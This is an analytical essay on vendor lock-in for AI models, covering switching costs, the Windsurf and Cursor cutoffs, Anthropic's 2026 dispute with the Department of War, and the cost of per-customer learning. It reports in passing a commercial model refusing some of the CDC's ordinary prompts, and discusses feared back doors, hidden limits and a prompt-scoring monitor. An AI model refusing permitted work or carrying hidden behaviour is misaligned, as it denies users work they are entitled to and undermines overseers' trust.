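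OpenAI had been expected to use Astra in both ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so one decision kept the model from all users of both products. Customers could not have made that decision themselves, because the evidence came from OpenAI's internal tests.

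## The cost of changing vendor

Premise 4 is that a customer that dislikes a vendor's prices, updates or release decisions cannot switch to another vendor cheaply. Economists studied the same problem in older industries, where one firm spends money on something useful only in its dealings with another.

### Hold-up and switching costs

In a 1978 article, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the example of a printer who leases a press to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. Once the press is in place, the printer is committed, and the publisher can cut its payment to just over $3,500. The printer will accept because nobody else would pay more. Economists call this hold-up, and here the publisher can gain up to $2,000 a day from it.

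A buyer may start with many suppliers to choose from. Once it has invested in ways that suit only one of them, it faces something close to a monopolist, even though the market looks as competitive as before. Oliver Williamson called this change, which makes hold-up possible, the "fundamental transformation".

With AI models, the customer usually makes the specialized investment. The retailer with the refund problem might compare four vendors on equal terms in January, then spend the spring fitting its prompts and tests to one vendor's model. By summer, the other three would be worse choices for this retailer than for a company choosing its first vendor, even if their models had not changed.

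In Paul Klemperer's work on switching costs, from the 1980s and 1990s, a vendor that expects to earn more from customers once they are locked in competes harder to sign them up, so prices start low and rise later. The early discount offsets some of what customers will overpay. But a vendor that charges everyone the same price cannot raise it for existing customers without putting off new ones, who may be worth more in a fast-growing market.

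AI vendors publish one price list for most customers, which gives a small business some protection. The protection is weaker for a company that negotiates its own contract, and it doesn't cover demands other than price, such as limits on how the customer may use the model.

### What has to be redone

*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), lists what can stop working when a programmer loses one vendor's model: prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and agent workflows. For a business, the list also includes internal approvals.

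The retailer wrote many of its prompt's instructions to correct one model's tendencies. The next model will have different tendencies, so someone has to rerun the tests and review the failures. Approvals can take longer still, because the retailer's security, privacy and legal staff have to vet a company they have never dealt with. A customer that buys through a cloud provider offering several vendors' models can avoid much of that work, but then depends more on the cloud provider.

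Tool connections let the assistant look up an order or issue a refund. Open standards, especially the Model Context Protocol, have made these connections easier to move between vendors. Anthropic published the protocol in 2024, and its main rivals adopted it. Many services also accept requests in OpenAI's format. Even so, OpenAI warns users who access its models through another company's gateway that compatibility varies and that some model-specific controls may not work.

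### State the vendor keeps

Even when a model is static, the vendor's software can build up material around it that the customer cannot take elsewhere, such as hidden reasoning. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply. Vendors usually show customers only a summary of these steps, partly to stop competitors from training on them, but a model does better on a long job if it can reread its earlier reasoning.

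OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning on its own servers or gives the customer's software an encrypted copy to send back with the next request. Google's Gemini 3 models return encrypted "thought signatures", and Google's API rejects some requests that involve tools if the signature is missing. Even when the customer holds the encrypted data, neither the customer nor another vendor's model can read it.

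The retailer would lose almost nothing here, since its conversations last a few minutes. A software company whose agent is three days into rewriting a payment system would lose the agent's reasons for what it has done so far. The company could let the agent finish before switching vendors, or have it write a handover note in plain language. Hidden reasoning therefore does the most harm when a customer has to leave suddenly with a lot of work in progress.

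Vendors may also store whole conversations. OpenAI's Assistants API kept them on OpenAI's servers as "threads". In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would close the service a year later and would not provide an automatic tool for moving old threads to the replacement. Customers who wanted to keep their history had to move it themselves, even if they were staying with OpenAI.

Memory need not tie customers to a vendor as much, because most of it is ordinary text. When Anthropic extended Claude's memory to more subscribers in October 2025, it let them export their notes and paste in notes from other chatbots. A vendor trying to win customers has good reason to make switching to it easy. Notes can also be useful after the move. Tablan and colleagues found that one company's model did better with notes written by another company's model. Customers are locked in when a vendor won't export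 their notes or stores them in a form only its own software can use. Patel expects much stronger lock-in once models learn from their customers' work.

### A ceiling on the premium

The earlier formula for the limit of a vendor's leverage covered the customer's whole planning period. Dividing it by the number of years gives the most a vendor can overcharge each year before the customer does better by leaving:

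yearly premium ≤ S/T + Q

As before, S is the switching cost and T is the planning period in years. Q is the yearly gap in value between the current model and the best alternative.

A hypothetical company spends $2 million a year on a hosted model. Switching to another vendor would cost it $600,000. If its current vendor retires the model, moving to that vendor's replacement would cost $400,000, nearly all of it for testing.

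| Work | Move to another vendor | Move to the same vendor's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting prompts for the new tests | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Repeating tests and reviewing failures | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Security, privacy and legal approvals | $100,000 | $0 |
| Tool connections | $60,000 | $0 |
| Stored conversations and unfinished jobs | $40,000 | $0 |
| Total | $600,000 | $400,000 |

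Suppose the alternative is equally good and the company plans two years ahead. While its current model stays available, the vendor can charge a premium of up to $600,000 / 2 = $300,000 a year, or 15% of the company's spending. Once the vendor retires the model, the company has to spend $400,000 whether it stays or leaves. Leaving then costs only $200,000 more than staying, so the maximum premium falls to $100,000 a year, or 5%.

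Forced replacement therefore weakens this company's lock-in, as it did the retailer's, if there is time to test both options. A vendor keeps more leverage if its upgrades go smoothly. If moving to the vendor's replacement cost only $100,000, leaving would cost $500,000 more than staying, and the ceiling would be $250,000 a year. Customers would welcome the easier upgrade, but it would also give them less reason to look at competitors.

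The result depends heavily on T, which is partly a guess about how long the competitor's better offer will last. A company that expects its own vendor to match the offer within a year has only one year to recover the cost of moving, so the original ceiling doubles to $600,000, or 30%. If the current model is worth $150,000 a year more than the alternative, the two-year ceiling also rises, to $450,000 before retirement and $250,000 after it.

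Customers can also pay to lower S in advance. Suppose this company spends $100,000 a year keeping a second vendor's model tested and approved, and this cuts the cost of leaving from $600,000 to $100,000. If the models are equally good, the two-year ceiling on the premium falls from $300,000 a year to $50,000. The backup is worth its cost if the vendor would otherwise charge close to the full premium. If competition already keeps prices down, the company is mostly paying for insurance against losing access.

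### How often customers switch

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a large stake in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025. Only 11% had switched vendors in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing vendor and 23% had made no change. These figures could reflect lock-in or customer satisfaction. If vendors overtake one another every few months, waiting for the next version can also be less work than switching.

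Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 chief information officers that year and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. The firm has invested in both OpenAI and Cursor. A company that uses several models may still find it hard to leave any one vendor, for example if it uses one for programming and another for customer support. Some respondents also said that agents had made switching harder, because changing the model can disrupt every step of a long task.

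Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use of models through APIs fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32%. In a fast-growing market, a vendor can keep most of its customers and still lose share because new spending goes elsewhere. The need to win new customers, which Klemperer's theory describes, therefore restrains vendors even when existing customers are stuck.

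Falling prices also suggest that vendors have limited power over customers with ordinary needs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. A vendor would struggle to charge a large premium for last year's abilities when competitors were selling them for a small fraction of last year's price.

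Prices for the newest models have fallen more slowly. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens at its launch in 2023, compared with $4 for Gemini 4 Carbon today. Carbon's introductory discount resembles Klemperer's pattern of a low price followed by a higher one, but it ended too soon to lock in many customers.

Customers may be paying a premium even as prices fall, because vendors' costs have also been falling and a vendor may pass on only part of the saving. Comparing what tied-in and new customers pay for the same service would provide stronger evidence. Google's rerouting comes closest to showing that staying with a vendor has a cost, since customers who do nothing when Google retires a model often end up paying the new model's price.

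### Anthropic and Windsurf

Price matters less when a vendor doesn't want the customer's business. Windsurf made a coding tool that relied heavily on Claude. In May 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude 4 later that month, it did not give Windsurf direct access, so users needed their own Anthropic accounts to use the new models in the tool.

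On June 3, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf looked for Claude capacity from other providers, withdrew the models from its free users and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Two days later, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships.

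The OpenAI deal collapsed in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues and licensed Windsurf's technology for about $2.4 billion. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company, and Anthropic then restored Windsurf's direct access to Claude.

Hold-up theory only partly fits this case. The publisher in the 1978 example wants to keep using the press for less money, while Anthropic turned down a customer that was willing to pay. The formula's ceiling doesn't protect a customer from such a refusal, because it assumes the vendor wants to keep the customer. The short notice also made leaving more expensive than a planned move, since Windsurf had to find capacity and change its product in the same week.

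### OpenAI and Cursor

A year later, OpenAI used the same power against Cursor, the coding company that retrains its Composer model every few hours. SpaceX had bought Cursor for roughly $60 billion. SpaceX already owned xAI, which develops Grok, so one of OpenAI's customers now belonged to a direct competitor.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on August 28, 2026, proposed to stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. The 76 days' notice was, according to OpenAI, the longest the contract provided. Cursor would keep its existing models until then but get no new ones, including the upcoming Astra.

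OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It pointed out that Twitter, now X, had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by an analyst at the market research firm IDC, treats this risk as serious because Cursor produces many model outputs on difficult programming work, which could help train Grok. It adds that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

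OpenAI also had a commercial motive. IDC expected the cutoff to strengthen OpenAI's Codex by removing a leading competitor's built-in access to the same models. This motive is hard to separate from concern about distillation, since either would lead a supplier to start by cutting off Cursor.

Developers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor. OpenAI published instructions for connecting a personal API key, installing Codex as an extension or going through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. A personal key worked only for chat and agents running on the developer's own computer, not for Cursor's code completion, automatic choice of model, cloud agents, scheduled automations or command-line tool. OpenAI would also have billed developers on top of what they paid Cursor.

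This arrangement would still have left some distillation risk, because OpenAI's replies would have appeared inside software that SpaceX owned. IDC suggests that OpenAI could have traced and punished misuse more easily, because it would have had a contract with each developer. OpenAI would also have gained a direct relationship with customers who had previously paid Cursor.

Cursor was better placed than Windsurf to cope. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of its AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). Truell had reason to play down the loss, but Cursor did have its own model, Composer, and already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). The greater danger was probably losing Astra and its successors,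 which would have hurt Cursor more if they pulled well ahead of the alternatives.

Anthropic kept supplying Claude to Cursor, although SpaceX also competed with Anthropic. IDC contrasts this with Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf and suggests that Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computing power probably influenced the decision. If so, the relationship resembles what Williamson called an exchange of hostages, in which each side holds something the other needs and so has less to fear from it. The retailer has nothing comparable to offer a vendor, but it doesn't make AI models, so no vendor has a competitive reason to cut it off. The two cutoffs, like Anthropic's limits on rival researchers at the launch of Fable 5, targeted companies or people that a vendor saw as competition.

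By December 3, three weeks after the planned cutoff date, OpenAI had made a new deal with SpaceX to keep its models in the tool, now called Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*; Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*).

OpenAI may have used the threat to get safeguards it wanted, or it may have reversed course to keep the revenue and its access to developers. Either way, Cursor's customers had to plan for a shutdown. A team that paid to move its automations to another model in October could not recover that money when the deal was renewed, so a threatened cutoff can be expensive for customers even if the vendor withdraws it.

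## Two disputes in 2026 over who could switch off or alter a model

OpenAI could give Cursor a cutoff date because it hosts its models. A customer that runs its own copy is harder to cut off, as two disputes between Anthropic and the US government showed in 2026. Both involved static models. In one, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) ran copies of Claude that Anthropic could not access. In the other, customers used Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as hosted models and lost access to both on the day the government issued an order against the models.

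### How the military got its own copies

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California described how Claude Gov differs from commercial Claude. Anthropic protects commercial Claude against misuse through training, safeguards that can intervene during use, and a usage policy that customers agree to follow. Claude Gov has only a limited monitoring safeguard, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot affect the model's replies. Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited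 lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The difference mattered in 2025, when the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the agency needed Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the incident against Anthropic, although they had no evidence that anyone at the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix.

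### The demand for all lawful uses

In fall 2025, the department wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

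On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department or its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

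Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The General Services Administration immediately suspended every Anthropic model on the shared AI service it runs for the government, and Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week.

The military gave itself 180 days to phase out Claude. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that it was still using the model through Palantir's Maven Smart System and had relied on it heavily to select targets in Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets there in the first 24 hours. The department was therefore using a model in a war just after calling its maker a security risk. There is no sign that Anthropic interfered.

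### What the government feared

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, set out the case in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could change Claude's behavior or disable it in the middle of an operation. He also warned of hidden biases or back doors, and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. At a hearing in Anthropic's lawsuit, a government lawyer said the company might in the future go from raising concerns to manipulating the software.

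Part of this mistrust came from the negotiations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic proposed that the department call it in real time when it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. That arrangement would have given Anthropic a say in military decisions as they happened. Anthropic would not have needed technical control over the model, as long as the department respected the contract.

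Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Before the department acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop that use.

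### The findings of August 27

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. Her technical findings address Michael's fears quite directly, though each leaves some questions open.

| What the government feared | What the court found | What Anthropic could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic disables Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed copy | It could try to persuade the contractor running the copy |
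| Claude drifts as Anthropic adds data | Deployed copies are static and cannot change on their own | Nothing in the copy itself |
| Anthropic changes Claude's behavior in an update | Anthropic must train a new model to replace the old one, and the department tests it before approving it | The behavior of the new model, where tests miss a change |
| Claude contains hidden biases or back doors | The government described no technical means for a back door and did not explain why its tests would miss a bias | What it trains into a model before delivery |

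In addition to the department's own testing, the cloud companies that run the models check each new version for security problems. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but does not conduct or supervise the evaluation. It also cannot see the department's prompts to Claude once the model is in use.

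These findings rest on Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not contest though it had every reason to. By the time of the ruling, its lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are a "black box". Their only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, based largely on its criticism of the department in the press.

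Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and gone beyond the law on supply chain risks. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about contract language, saying they were "very close". The government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. Lin accepted, however, that the department could choose another AI vendor whenever it liked.

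The static weights helped the customer here. Michael's fear of drift applies to a model that keeps receiving changes from its maker, but the department keeps the version of Claude Gov it approved until it installs another. Google's customers did not have that choice when Gemini 2.5 Pro was rerouted.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. He works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government in the second case. His objection has some force for planning, because a commander does not want to learn during an operation that a contract forbids something. But the department could read both limits in advance, and it had worked under them since it began using Claude and had not reported any risk. Uncertainty about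 models that Anthropic has not trained yet is a harder problem, which the second court considered.

### The D.C. Circuit and the next version

The second law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under it. In April the judges declined to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtained AI during a war.

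By the oral argument in May, the dispute had moved far from the kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting the kill switch concern aside, because the department would still be worried about an unpredictable model. The argument also covered the speed of AI development, including a prediction that AI would be totally different within three months.

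The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026. Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Much of the disagreement with the California ruling comes from the wording of the two laws. The law Lin applied defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it. The 2018 law covers "any person" who might do similar things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

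The outcome then depended on what "manipulate" means. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took it to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. On that reading, a vendor qualifies if it openly forbids a use and can build the prohibition into its product, even if it has no bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association, opposes the ruling and had joined a brief in the case.

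Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior through training in each new version, and that the department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". As an argument, it has several steps:

1. The department can keep its present copy, but that copy will fall behind.
2. It will therefore need new versions.
3. Anthropic trains those versions and can influence what they will and won't do.
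4. Anthropic has refused to allow certain lawful uses, so it might train a version that refuses them.

This resembles the argument that static weights give vendors power, but its first step is stronger for an army than for most businesses. A military system can become inadequate simply because an opponent has a better one, while the retailer's assistant can keep answering refund questions with a two-year-old model.

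The argument's second step is weaker, because the department needs new models but does not need them from Anthropic. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. If he was right, Anthropic could ask for very little before the department would be better off leaving. The department did leave, over two contract terms, and Anthropic's control over future training did not prevent it.

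The third step also applies to every vendor, since OpenAI, Google and xAI shape their models through training too. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Excluding Anthropic removes one company with stated limits on military use, but the department remains just as dependent on training it doesn't control unless it trains its own models.

It is harder to judge whether testing breaks the link between the third and fourth steps. The department would probably notice if a new version refused ordinary targeting work, but its tests might miss a rare or well-hidden behavior. One of the methods Anthropic listed for its hidden limits on Fable 5 was a small set of extra weights. Such weights could in principle be included in a copy that a customer runs, though there is no evidence of anything similar in Claude Gov.

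The majority did not require the department to look for a narrower remedy, such as examining each contractor's use of Claude. It said Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

Henderson thought the surrounding words in the law, including "sabotage" and "maliciously", limited "manipulate" to subversive acts carried out by deception, but Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also pointed out that, under the ruling, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her dissent raises a problem that the majority's reasoning leaves out, which is that the government can use a vendor's theoretical power over future versions as a reason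 to demand obedience from it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and the full court could rehear the case and still reach the same result.

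### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While that case was pending, the government showed it could act much faster against a hosted model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. An export-control order on June 12 led it to shut down both models for all customers that day. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the models returned on July 1 with changed safeguards.

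Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreign nationals, so a shutdown for everyone went well beyond their usual targets. Part of the reason may be that American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A vendor that cannot quickly check every user's nationality has few ways to comply except by cutting off everyone.

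Customers had the models for three days and then went without them for 19. Anyone who had begun relying on them had to use something else or wait. The loss was probably small for most businesses, because few can test and approve a new model in three days. The retailer's assistant, for example, would still have been running on the model it used in May.

The customers who adopted Fable 5 fastest had the most to lose. A software company that gave it a week-long programming job on June 10 would have lost the model's hidden reasoning partway through, even if the company had requested a fixed snapshot.

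A similar shutdown a year after launch would do far more damage. The hypothetical company spends $100,000 a year keeping a second vendor's model tested and approved. If it loses $20,000 a day without its main model, a 19-day outage costs it $380,000. Assuming the backup prevents nearly all of that loss, it is worth paying for if such outages happen more often than about once every four years. Before June 2026, a company might reasonably have expected a government to shut down a leading American model much less often than that.

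The models returned on July 1 with the same names but different safeguards, so a customer that had finished its tests by June 12 could not assume that the results still held.

### What hosting explains

Anthropic made all the models in these disputes, and all of them were static. What it could do to a customer's model depended on who was running it.

| | Claude Gov on the department's systems | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as hosted models |
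|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic switch it off? | No | Yes, and it did so the same day |
| Could Anthropic change the safeguards around it? | Not on a deployed copy | Yes, and it did so before July 1 |
| Who decided when to install a new version? | The department, after testing | Anthropic, subject to the government's order |
| Who trained the next version? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| How did the government end its use? | It told its own offices to remove it within 180 days | It issued an order affecting one company |

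The fourth row is the only one that is the same in both columns and the only one that follows from static weights. Anthropic could have switched off Fable 5 just as easily on June 12 even if the model had been learning from its users.

The comparison is imperfect because the government was a customer in one dispute and a regulator in the other. The 180 days also reflect how much the military depended on Claude, since it could have stopped using the model sooner if it had been willing to go without. The department also lacked complete control of its copies, because it received Claude through contractors, and a contractor that runs a model can usually switch it off. That may be why an Anthropic executive's question to Palantir caused such alarm.

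The difference in speed still makes sense, because removing customer-run copies requires somebody to find each one and get its owner to act. In February the government needed separate instructions for each agency, even though it was giving orders to its own employees. In June a single order affected every customer of two models, including foreign companies that had no say in American policy. Any government with authority over a vendor could do the same. A customer that worries about its vendor's intentions therefore also has to consider what the vendor's government might order the vendor to do.

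Governments can use a vendor's control over a model to change it as well as to withdraw it. For example, if Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have had to supply Claude without its two restrictions. For copies already on military systems, that would have meant little more than deleting two clauses, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. But if a future version had refused the restricted work because of its training, the government would also have had to make Anthropic retrain the model, or find someone else who could.

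## Whether models that learn on the job would spread power

The military could run its copies of Claude without Anthropic, but it still depended on the company for the next version. If those copies had improved by learning on the job, the military would have needed new versions less urgently. Most customers, however, use hosted models, and the vendor keeps what those models learn. Continual learning could therefore weaken or strengthen vendors, depending on whether models learn on the customer's systems or the vendor's.

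### Three places to keep what a model learns

Suppose the retailer's assistant can learn from the shopper who corrected its refund date. With pooled learning, the vendor combines that correction with lessons from all its other customers in one shared model, so the retailer's competitors benefit too. Cursor does something close to this when it retrains Composer on its users' reactions. With separate learning, the vendor keeps separate weights for each customer, perhaps as an adapter, and only this retailer's assistant improves. The retailer could also keep the weights and run the learning itself, on its own or rented computers.

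| | Pooled learning by the vendor | Separate learning on the vendor's computers | Learning on weights the customer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the result | The vendor | The vendor holds the file, and the contract decides whether the customer may take it | The customer, within the base model's license |
| Who can remove a lesson | The vendor, but it cannot reliably take out one customer's share | The vendor, most simply by deleting the customer's file | The customer, most simply by going back to a saved copy |
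| What leaving costs | Access to what the model learned from everyone else | Whatever the model learned about this customer's business | Nothing already learned, but a new base model needs teaching again |

The most a vendor can overcharge each year is the quality gap plus the switching cost divided by the number of years in the customer's planning period. Pooled learning widens the gap if the vendor has more users than its rivals, while separate learning raises the switching cost. If the model at the hypothetical company that would pay $600,000 to change vendor had been learning for a year, and teaching a replacement took another $500,000 of staff time, the most the vendor could overcharge over a two-year planning period would rise from $300,000 a year to $550,000.

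### Merging copies

A vendor can combine pooled and separate learning. An essay from Pathways AI describes a cycle in which every user gets an agent that learns, and the vendor repeatedly merges the agents' weights to improve the general model. The simplest way to merge is to average the weights of copies that started from the same model. If a weight starts at 0.50 and training moves it to 0.56 in a copy that handles refunds and 0.46 in one that handles warranties, the merged weight is 0.51. Averaging dilutes what each copy learned and can make the changes cancel out, but according to the essay, it often recovers a large fraction of what the separate copies could do.

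Averaging models works only when their weights correspond. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) built new models by combining members of the DeepSeek-V3 family, which share one architecture. Nobody could average a copy of Claude with a copy of Gemini this way. A vendor that hosts thousands of copies of one model is in the best position to merge them. Its customers cannot, because they do not hold the weights.

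Pathways AI predicts that companies will merge their own departments' models, but that security and privacy will rule out merging between companies. Patel thinks pooling what models learn across users may be technically harder than updating one user's weights, but that vendors will solve it in time. In his earlier essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he passes on Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialized agents could bring what they learn back to a central model, which would train on it in batches. The weights would not need to match, but the central model's owner would still get what all the agents learned.

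### Patel's case for the vendors

In his August 2026 predictions, Patel argues that continual learning will give leading laboratories a lasting advantage that they now lack, because the best model will attract more people with harder work and their feedback will extend its lead. According to Cursor, a developer can simulate the computer that runs a coding agent's commands much more easily than the person directing the agent, so training on real users avoids errors that simulated users introduce. This suggests that feedback from real users is hard to replace.

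Patel expects customers to be locked in, and compares changing vendor to firing an employee with months of experience at the company and training a new one from scratch. He thinks this will let vendors charge high margins. The comparison is weaker if the customer keeps a record of its corrections, because a new model, unlike a new employee, might be able to learn from the whole record in one training run. The customer would still have to pay for the training and testing, and some of what the old model learned might not be in the record.

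Patel writes that companies will foresee the lock-in, but that avoiding it may mean giving up a model that improves with every session. He expects laboratories to offer discounts to customers who let a model train on their work, especially if it is difficult and valuable, and perhaps to deny their best models to those who refuse. A small customer would find that hard to resist. The retailer's refund conversations are much like any other shop's, so a vendor could do without them and learn from the shops that agree.

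One of Patel's predictions, if it came true, would reduce vendors' power. If models learn mainly from use, a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself misses the experience that competitors gain by releasing theirs. Anthropic would then have lost four months of learning by delaying the release of Mythos for that long. Vendors would have a reason to stop withholding improvements, and the ability to withhold them is the only power that follows directly from static weights.

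### Checking the cost of a personal model

Patel's remaining argument concerns the cost of running a separate model for each customer. To write the next token of a reply, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. Reading takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single reply, but the chip can read the weights once and use them for many replies at the same time. The two steps take equally long when the number of simultaneous replies, B, is

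B = (arithmetic speed / memory speed) × (total weights / weights used per token)

Patel's figures come from *Reiner Pope*, his April 2026 interview with the chief executive of MatX, a chip startup in which Patel has invested. Pope puts the first ratio at about 300 on most graphics chips. The second ratio is above 1 because DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits many of its layers into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. In the study notes for the interview, Patel assumes the model uses 32 of its 256 experts. That gives a second ratio of 8 and a batch of 300 × 8 = 2,400.

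Patel has the wrong number of experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model uses 8 of its 256 selectable experts for each token, plus one that is always on. In all, it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, a ratio of about 18, so the formula gives about 5,400 simultaneous replies. Patel's "more than 2,400" is therefore correct, but the true figure is more than twice that.

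His 100-fold penalty for a single user also holds up. For one reply, the chip reads only the 37 billion weights in use, but reading them still takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. A lone user would therefore pay roughly 300 times as much per token as someone sharing a full batch. Pope says the difference can reach a thousandfold. The difference is smaller for long conversations, because the chip also has to read stored data for each conversation, and batching does not spread that reading across users.

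A medium-sized company would still be at a disadvantage. With 100 replies in progress, the chips would have to read nearly all the experts, and each token would cost about 50 times as much as in a full batch. Pope calculates that a batch of 2,000 produces about 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of Gemini's worldwide traffic the year before, as he remembered it. A bank running thousands of agents might reach that level, but the retailer never would.

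Adapters avoid most of Patel's 100-fold cost penalty because a server can run the shared base model for every customer in one batch, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains. *S-LoRA* (2023) showed that this could work with thousands of adapters. In *Compress then Serve* (2024), a server with more than 1,000 compressed adapters kept 80% of the base model's speed, which makes each token about 25% more expensive.

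Adapters also save memory. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts a typical adapter at about 1% of the model's size, or 2 gigabytes in its example. At that size, adapters for 500 customers would take up 1 terabyte, plus about 200 gigabytes for the base model they share. Five hundred full copies of the model would take up 100 terabytes. Serving adapters of different sizes together slows down the smaller ones, but this is a scheduling problem, much less serious than losing the benefits of batching.

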